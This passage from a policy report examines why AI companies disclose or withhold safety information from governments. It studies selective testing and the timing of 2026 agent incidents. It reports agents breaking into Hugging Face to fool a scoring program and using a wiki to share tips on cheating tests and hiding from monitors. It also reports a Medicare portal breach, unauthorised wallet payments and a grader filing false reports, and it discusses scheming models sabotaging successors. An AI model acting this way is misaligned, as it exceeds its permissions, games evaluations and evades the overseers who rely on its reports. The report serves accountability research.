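Real companies sometimes disclose more than this reasoning predicts. Smith notes that managers often announce bad news, and suggests they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear lawsuits if they delay. The example leaves out both motives because its companies care only about how outsiders value them today. An AI company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has more reason to be open, and Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications.

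### Choosing whether and how to test

Even if outsiders give untested companies the benefit of the doubt, a company in the example gains by testing in secret when the test is free, because it can publish a good score and hide a bad one. It has a 41% chance of a score it will hide, which leaves it with a valuation of 41.4, and a 59% chance of a score it will publish, which will average about 71. Its expected valuation is 58.6, compared with 41.4 if it doesn't test. Testing is worthwhile unless it costs more than the difference, about 17 points.

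Companies may well have reason to avoid some tests. A serious test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs scarce experts and may delay a launch. A company that finds a danger might also have to postpone its product, and could have a harder time defending itself in court than if it had never tested.

A company may not want to run even a cheap test if outsiders can see that it has done so. They will assume the worst if it then publishes nothing, so it will publish its score and be valued at that score, which is 50 on average. Outsiders would also value the company at 50 if they knew it hadn't tested. Since the company gains nothing on average by testing, any cost is a reason not to.

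A law that makes companies publish every result they have can discourage testing, because companies can no longer hide a bad score. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, analysed a firm that investigates its own product and may be fined for withholding what it finds. Stricter enforcement reduced selective reporting but also made the firm investigate less, so the best policy in their analysis doesn't always eliminate selective reporting. A government that wants to know about a particular danger may therefore need to ask for the test itself, as well as any results the company already has.

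Companies that do test usually choose the test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers in this position and concluded that simple pass/fail tests were likely to dominate the market. AI developers often report results in a similar form, stating that a model stays below a danger threshold in their own safety policy. Readers don't learn how far below the threshold it stayed. DeMarzo and colleagues calculated that raising the standard for a pass could give buyers better information, but a developer that writes its own safety policy also sets the standard.

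A company also chooses which results to put in a system card, since it may have hundreds and readers will absorb only a few. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a salesman reports his most favourable facts and a careful buyer assumes that whatever he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported. Officials who read a card with five reassuring results should make a similar assumption about the tests it omits, at least if they know the company ran more than five.

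### Are people suspicious enough?

Unravelling also depends on how outsiders react to silence. If outsiders in the example always valued silent companies at 50, every company below 50 could hide indefinitely.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested how people react to silence in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully to another player, the receiver, or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. Reporting was free and receivers knew that senders had seen the number, so the game met the conditions for unravelling. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 whenever the sender said nothing, so any sender with a higher number would report it.

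Senders reported high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of their silence. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected others to do. Senders' beliefs about the receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and strongly related to how much they withheld. This suggests that senders mostly understood the game and stayed silent because they correctly expected silence to work.

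A fairly small number of trusting readers can stop silence from unravelling. Go back to the example with free disclosure and every company tested, and suppose that a quarter of the audience values any silent company at 50 while everyone else reasons correctly. If companies care about the average opinion, the threshold solves

T = ¼ × 50 + ¾ × T/2, so T = 20.

The trusting quarter therefore protects as many silent companies as a disclosure cost of 10 points did.

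Government experts should be more sceptical than players in a number game, and they have more time to think, but they seldom get much feedback. Jin and colleagues found the problem when players did not get repeated feedback. A receiver who guesses 3 and immediately learns that the number was 1 will probably guess lower next time, whereas an official who gives a silent developer the benefit of the doubt may never find out what it was hiding.

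### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments shows how hard it is to interpret silence in practice. The researchers divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and, for each of the 16 companies, looked for evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They ignored leaks and news reports, so companies could control their scores by deciding what to publish.

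If companies had published evidence of every promise they kept, a score of zero would mean that a company had not kept its promise. The average score was 53%, with Apple lowest at 13% and OpenAI highest at 83%. On that assumption, the typical company had done only about half of what it promised.

Disclosure varied from promise to promise. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Smith's account of competition helps explain this. A firm readily publishes evidence of a technical lead because it impresses investors and discourages rivals, but the firm is more reluctant when good news would also encourage competitors. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its model's limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing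 agreements.

Companies may not always want to advertise a capable model. Smith cites Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 work on firms facing an outsider who can harm them and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of those cases, the firms disclose only middling results. A developer that saw the government put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 could have a similar reason to keep quiet about an exceptional model of its own.

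Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 had published no evidence on it. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right with so many zeros and no score above 67%.) Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

Secrecy could explain many of those zeros, since even the best companies stay silent when disclosure would hurt them enough, but inaction would produce the same score. Some companies may also score zero because, as Wang and colleagues note, they largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues also found that companies often bury documents or take them down, so the researchers' search may have missed some evidence.

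Officials can narrow the possibilities by asking what harm disclosure would have done. A company gives a thief little help by confirming that it has an insider-threat programme, as Anthropic did, so silence about whether a programme exists is more worrying than silence about how it works. The clearest case is the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. A reward works only if people know about it, so a company that offers one has a strong reason to publicise it. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise. Secrecy is a poor explanation for those scores, and most of the eight had probably done little.

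High scores need the same care. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, but many got full marks because they made no such products. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74% on all the promises, compared with 41% for the other companies. Members may have scored higher without being much more careful, because the Forum publishes guidance intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, and most members are large firms with plenty of staff to write reports. A published document also shows only that a company claims to do something, not that anyone has checked.

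### Newer scores for openness and safety

Later surveys don't suggest that AI companies are steadily disclosing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average fell to 40, from 58 in the 2024 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people used the models after release. Part of the fall may be due to changes to the index, which added indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

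The 2024 edition had shown a rise from 37 to 58. Much of that rise came from the researchers inviting developers to send them information. On average, each developer disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators. The companies had evidently been willing to release these facts but had not bothered until someone asked. A government that treated their earlier silence as proof of bad practice would have been wrong at least some of the time.

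The large frontier developers scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to earn a top one. In terms of the worked example, outsiders punish total silence but give little extra credit for the last few disclosures, which may be the ones a government most needs.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices rather than their openness. For its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts reviews public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower.

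These grades still depend heavily on what companies disclose. A company that works carefully but discloses little could do badly on both indices because of its secrecy, so officials shouldn't count the two results as independent warnings. The panel may still have been right to mark companies down for silence, because giving them the benefit of the doubt would leave those with poor practices even less reason to disclose them.

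### Late and missing system cards

Silence about a released model is easier to interpret, because officials know that the model exists and when it came out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card (its name for a system card) and published one about three weeks later. In the meantime, it told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. Google therefore had results it had not yet published while people were already using the model, which ruled out the innocent explanation in Dye's argument, that the company had nothing to disclose.

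The delay did not show that the results were bad, since a company may need time to write up its tests and competition encourages it to launch first. But a government deciding whether a new model needed urgent attention would have had to do so without the card. The theory of unravelling is little help here because, in its simplest form, companies choose once between disclosure and silence. In practice a company can also disclose late, and officials who assume the worst on the first day may have to revise their view three weeks later.

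OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and did not plan to publish one. It told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. This was reasonable if GPT-4.1 added little to the abilities of models OpenAI had already documented, but without a card to check, outsiders had to take the company's word for that.

Labels such as "experimental" and "not frontier" make silence harder to interpret, much as the untested companies do in the worked example. Some models with these labels really are minor or unfinished, but a company with an awkward result can give its model the same label. Officials can make silence easier to interpret by settling in advance which releases need a card, and by asking a silent company whether it has tested the model, when, and for what. Answering yes or no reveals few trade secrets, so a company has fewer good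 excuses for refusing to answer than for not publishing. A company could still lie, so asking works much better if there is a penalty for false answers.

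## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about timing and selection?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own.) That summer, U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that OpenAI refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). By 16 October, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most had happened in May or June, before the congressmen wrote.

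Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Reporters, independent researchers and an Australian senator have since revealed many of the dates, so these incidents are unusually good evidence of how long companies take to tell outsiders about a problem and what they leave out.

A company may be late to report an incident because it doesn't know what its agents have done, because it doesn't think it has to report the event, or because it would rather keep quiet. Officials waiting for news can't tell which reason applies, but the remedies differ. A reporting deadline won't help if the company hasn't noticed the problem. Better monitoring might, but not if the company wants to hide what it finds.

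| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 8–13 July | Staff saw warning signs from late May; OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| Takeover of a German wiki | From mid-May | OpenAI gave no date when it confirmed the case; researchers suspect June | Researchers and Reuters published on 4 September |
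| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Attempt by an automated grader to file false reports | 6 October | By 16 October | By 16 October |

### Two months of missed warnings

OpenAI's agents began misbehaving about two months before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents on an internal service. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they came to use the service as a message board. On 26 May an agent also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours in late May.

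On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the service, and it failed. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing then resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board, although other staff had traced suspicious activity to it eight days earlier.

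By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an alarm about OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation. The company discovered on 20 July that its agents were the attackers and said so publicly the next day.

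If an official had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked anyone, the company could have answered honestly that it knew of no attack, so a penalty for lying would not have changed its answer.

OpenAI was partly responsible for its own ignorance. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running that software on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Officials would have had to require the monitoring itself, as they would with tests that a company never runs.

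OpenAI found more incidents, including the breach of the Australian portal, once it reviewed billions of past agent runs. In mid-October it published four cases from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. In one of them, an agent paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

### What OpenAI's early accounts left out

OpenAI published its first account quickly, a day after it identified its agents and while the investigation was still going on. The account was also fairly candid. OpenAI (2026) named one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, disclosed that a more capable unreleased model had also taken part, and admitted that it had reduced the safeguards for the test.

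The post did not mention that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. On 5 August, OpenAI employees described some of the agents' May activity at a security conference, and the company disclosed the missed warnings in a full report on 26 August. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

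The extent of the damage also took time to emerge. Hugging Face announced in July that it had counted more than 17,000 automated actions by the attacker. According to Axios, OpenAI's August report revealed that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's first explanation of the attack, in a July post, was at least partly wrong. It said the agents were looking for the answers to a test of hacking ability. Outside reviewers later concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, so this was probably an honest mistake. The difference still matters to an official deciding what to do next, because stolen answers are a security problem, while agents that try to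 deceive the scorer cast doubt on the test results that companies give to governments.

On 28 July OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. In its August report, it disclosed that another internal model, from the same family as its forthcoming Astra model, had gained administrator access inside OpenAI on 19 July. Both statements can be true, because the July statement covered only Hugging Face. But anyone who wanted to know whether OpenAI's next product was safe would have found it more reassuring than the full facts.

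Forlini points out that the August report also left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and examples of the agents' messages that the company's staff had already shown at the conference. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems. A company may have good reason to withhold code that could help another attacker, but that reason does not obviously apply to the instructions.

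Anthropic's early accounts were incomplete too. In September, IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reported that both companies had acknowledged their incidents went further than they first said. A government that receives an early report should probably treat it as provisional and ask for updates. Waiting until the company had all the facts would have delayed news of the Hugging Face attack by five weeks.

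### A review on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate part of the incident. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They didn't have time to read all of this themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

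OpenAI decided what the review would cover. It limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the records the reviewers examined came from 7 July or later. The review excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

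The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July. It contains much less about who at OpenAI knew of the warnings in May and June and why they did not act, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account. A government deciding whether the company can supervise its own agents would need independent evidence on both questions.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate to keep their access. METR took no payment from OpenAI beyond free use of its models, but it acknowledged a concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. That concern affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, although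 METR stands by its conclusions.

In OpenAI's favour, it had planned only a two-day visit but invited the reviewers back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they pointed out gaps. In September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied the reviewers any information they requested (Blumenthal, 2026). METR's account suggests that OpenAI mostly had not, and that the scope limited the review more than any refusal did.

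### A case OpenAI did not think it had to report

While OpenAI was dealing with Hugging Face, it did not disclose that other agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki about programming. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From mid-May, agents made more than 15,000. They used the pages to exchange advice on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, reconstructed the events from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI had known for weeks.

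OpenAI confirmed the case a day later. It had treated the takeover as misalignment, meaning model behaviour that developers did not intend, and considered it "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. In the same statement, which Gizmodo also covered, OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such events, wrote that it was "past time" to define one, and promised a framework within weeks.

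This has some merit. Anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents did not need to break in. No American law required OpenAI to report what they did, since California's SB 53 covers only much more serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines, but that the wiki case did not clearly fit any of the code's categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* included a section on critical safety incidents and external reporting, but there was no agreed rule for less serious events.

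The argument that OpenAI had already shared similar cases is less convincing. A second case of the same unwanted behaviour in a different place is evidence that the first was not a fluke, and officials need to know about repeats to judge how common the behaviour is. The wiki case might also have been a warning, since it began in May and closely resembled the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An official who heard about it in June would have had good reason to ask what OpenAI's other agents were doing.

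OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September. It explains which examples of misalignment the company will report, how it will handle disclosure and what each report will include. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. That could matter as much as the public reports, because in May a team had seen the warning signs but the leaders who later needed to know about them had not.

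OpenAI calls the framework voluntary, and the early results are mixed. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, when an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload false reports of its findings. OpenAI published that case within ten days, but usually took months to publish the cases from May and June.

The reports can also leave out facts that a government would want. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately respond when Fortune asked which it was. Readers can't tell from this which government was involved or whether OpenAI had warned it.

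### Weeks of silence

OpenAI may also have kept quiet about the wiki deliberately. In Nolan's account of the Reuters report, unnamed employees said they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and a spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. These denials are about lawyers, but the employees, at least in Nolan's summary, complained about executives.

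OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the wiki. The Nightingale researchers suspect that employees found out and shut the agents down, because the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Blumenthal understood their findings to mean that the company knew by June. If so, OpenAI already knew when it published its 28 July update, which disclosed that agents had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more during other tests, but did not mention the wiki. It is plausible that OpenAI deliberately kept silent, but the evidence is anonymous testimony and an inference from website traffic.

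On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, as EU law may have required, but it would not say when the report had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had considered the case serious enough to report to the Commission while keeping it from the public. If it arrived later, the press coverage may have prompted it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, which people outside OpenAI and the Commission cannot judge without the date.

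Much more is known about the Australian case. On 19 June an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to work out what happened next.

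OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours and took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

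The whole process took about 92 days. OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 of them, then knew for at least 29 without telling Australia. The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. A deadline that began when OpenAI became aware of the breach could have shortened only the middle period.

OpenAI may have needed some of the 29 days to check what the agent had done. In its email, it reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. But it could have warned the agency before finishing its checks, as it did with Hugging Face, which it notified almost as soon as it found the connection. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then. OpenAI also confirmed the wiki case just a day after the press reported it. Two cases are too few to prove much, and the Hugging Face attack was more serious, but OpenAI seems to have moved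 fastest when outsiders already knew that something had happened.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems. The released messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A company that is free to choose when it publishes can leave officials little time to prepare, even after telling them about a breach.

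### Disclosures that no American law required

Despite the delay, OpenAI told Australia about a break-in that the government might never have discovered by itself. Services Australia evidently had not noticed it, and its staff needed several days to confirm the weakness even after OpenAI pointed it out.

Companies had also volunteered a good deal of information before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more on condition of anonymity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for a study METR published in May. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused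 another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

Anthropic accounts for most of the public incidents on METR's list largely because it described them in its system cards in enough detail for METR to use. An official who ranked companies by their number of known incidents would penalise the ones that disclose the most.

One disclosure also seems to have led to others. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean that nothing had happened there. Reports of incidents at two of those companies soon followed. CNN published *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*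 in August, and The Indian Express reported in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, that Google had confirmed break-ins by its own AI.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models then broke into real systems. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless and found no attempt to conceal it. The four incidents did not include a case that British government testers reported.

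There are good reasons to think OpenAI's disclosure contributed to the ones that followed, though the order of events does not prove that it caused them. It gave other developers a reason to search their own records. It also made an admission less damaging, because a company that came forward in August was no longer the only one with the problem. Staying silent had become riskier, since reporters and researchers were looking for other cases. By the start of August, Reuters' sources had revealed that OpenAI's own review was finding more incidents, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had linked OpenAI's agents to a dozen more websites.

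Coming forward also exposed OpenAI to legal action. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company that it may have broken state and federal law (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told it to preserve its records, including those of any earlier intrusions, and asked it to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe. Later that month, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. States may eventually use these powers to get the answers that OpenAI refused to give Ryan and Casar. But the prospect of legal action also gives other companies a reason to hesitate before reporting a break-in that nobody else has noticed.

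That company would have to weigh the legal risk of speaking against the chance that someone else finds out. OpenAI stayed silent about the wiki, but the incident came out because the agents had left thousands of edits on a public website. Hugging Face could investigate because the attack had left evidence on its own servers. An agent that misbehaves only inside its developer's network leaves no such evidence for outsiders, and there may have been many incidents of this kind. An OpenAI employee told Time, in a remark that Blumenthal quoted, that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

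## Why is the use of models inside companies so hard to see?

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and governments learn very little about this period. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, found few public examples of this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

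The wait has probably become shorter since then. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The length of the wait is often unknown. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that METR had the model for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's own staff may have had it for much longer.

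### What a model can do inside the company

Staff may use a model without the safeguards, usage limits and logging that apply to customers. For research, companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that staff may be able to rewrite an internal model's instructions or connect it to other AI systems. A company can also let the model read and change private code and start training runs.

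A model with these permissions can help build its successor. Stix and colleagues expect future models to propose experiments, write the code, run it on the company's chips and add the results to the shared codebase. Human engineers normally review such code, but a model could produce it faster than they can read it.

Problems in one model could therefore spread to the next. Researchers call a model "scheming" if it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped with training could tamper with its successor's data or tests, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over time and be hard to detect. A government that tested only the finished successor would not learn how it was made. Stix and colleagues' other main worry is that very fast progress inside one company could give it economic and political power before anyone outside noticed.

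They admitted that much of this was speculation because companies published so little. Some later evidence supports their view. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with reduced safeguards, and one of them was unreleased.

Companies may also come to prefer keeping their best models to themselves. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work might earn a company more if used internally than if sold, because competitors could then use it too. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. The large developers still released new models throughout 2026, but Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

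### Few outside witnesses

When a company releases a model, officials can learn about it from customers who complain, researchers who test it, journalists who investigate it and competitors who look for its weaknesses. The developer usually publishes a system card as well. Internal use produces none of this information. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators can't reliably determine which models a company is using internally, what those models can do, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules.

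That leaves the company's employees as the main witnesses. To report a problem, an employee has to recognise it, realise that a regulator would want to know about it, and accept some risk to their career even where the law protects them. Those who do come forward are likely to describe something that went wrong, so officials would still have no account of normal use to compare it with.

A company also has less reason to be careful when outsiders can't see its model fail. It invests in product safety partly because a public failure would drive away customers and damage its reputation. Stix and colleagues argue that these incentives are weaker for a model that only staff use.

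### Six months of use and 30 days of access

If a government's access to a model is timed from its release, officials miss most of a long period of internal use. Suppose a company's staff start using a model on day 0 and the company releases it on day 180. The government gets access 30 days before the release, the most that the June 2026 order provides for. Officials can then examine the model for 30 of the 180 days before release, or 17%, and may not know that it exists during the first 150.

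| Internal use before release | Government access before release | Share of the period officials could see |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 30 days | 17% |
| 180 days | 7 days | 4% |
| 42 days, as with Mythos Preview | 30 days | 71% |
| Any length, with no release | None | 0% |

If people use the model for a year after its release, the government could examine it for 395 of its 545 days in use, or 72%. But officials would miss the first five months, when the model is furthest ahead of anything on sale.

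Even the 17% figure overstates how much officials can see of models' use inside companies. Officials who borrow a model can measure its abilities, but they don't learn what the company used it for, which systems it could change or what went wrong. They may also receive a different version from the one the company's staff used in earlier months.

By the time officials test a model, the company may already have a better one. Suppose its staff start using a new model every 90 days, and the company keeps each one internal for 180 days. If officials first test model A on day 150, staff have already been using model B for 60 days. When model A goes on sale on day 180, staff start using model C. Officials on this schedule never test the company's most advanced model. They would do better if the company shared models during development, as Anthropic said in 2025 that it did with government researchers,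 but the company decides when to start sharing.

### Laws that wait for a release

Many laws and bills also depend on release dates. Kwon and Casper reviewed the rules that Europe, California and New York had adopted by January 2026, along with a bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let the government request code, training data and model weights from developers. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, and its enforcement relies on banning deployment by developers that don't comply. That ban would put little pressure on a developer with no plans to release a model.

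California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a similar definition, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Both laws deal with internal use separately. Among other things, they call for developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively".

In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that most definitions of deployment could be read to include internal use. California and New York later passed laws with narrower definitions, so they rely heavily on separate rules to cover internal use.

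Rules that require an assessment at fixed points also suit products better than internal models. A product has to stay fairly stable between versions because customers depend on it, but staff can retrain an internal model or give it new tools every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, makes small changes throughout February, and by March may have a much more capable system. If the company judges each change too small to report, the regulator won't hear about any of them until the next periodic summary. Europe's code of practice ties new assessments to changes in the model instead of the calendar, but the developer still decides whether a change is big enough to require one.

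The hardest problem to fix is that a regulator may need information about a company before it can demand any. Whether a law covers a company can depend on how much computing power it used, what its models can do and how it uses them. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators often can't demand these facts until they have shown that the law applies. To address this, New York is making large developers register with the state and renew every two years, while California has no register. Officials in New York will be able to see from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running.

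### What companies say about their own use

Anthropic has published more about its internal models than the law probably required. Its system card for Mythos Preview gave the date staff received the model and described a 24-hour review before they could use it. In February 2026 the company published a risk report that considered, among other dangers, whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally trained Mythos Preview on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions there. It said it was unsure how much this had affected the model.

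Google DeepMind and OpenAI discuss internal risks in their safety policies. A policy describes what a company intends to do about its models, while a risk report describes models it is already using, so an official can't compare the two. The Future of Life Institute sends every company the same questionnaire for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but only three of the 34 questions are about internal deployment.

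In a complaint reported by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control.

The numbers that executives quote are even harder to compare. In 2024 Google used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the figure at his company was about 90%. One company might count every line that a model suggested and an engineer accepted, while another might count only code that a model wrote alone. Delaney and colleagues prefer to measure the share of programming tasks that a model can complete in the company's real codebase. They concede that nobody has settled how to count the tasks or how much human help to allow.

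The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how fast research is moving. If researchers spend a quarter of their time writing code and AI does 90% of that work, they save about 22% of their time and can work at most 1.3 times as fast. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI development, a government would learn more from other figures that Delaney and colleagues recommend, such as the computing power spent on experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people, or the cost of running models for research compared with researchers' salaries. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, urges companies to publish such figures now, but the think tank also wants Congress to require transparency about the risks.

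### California's confidential summaries

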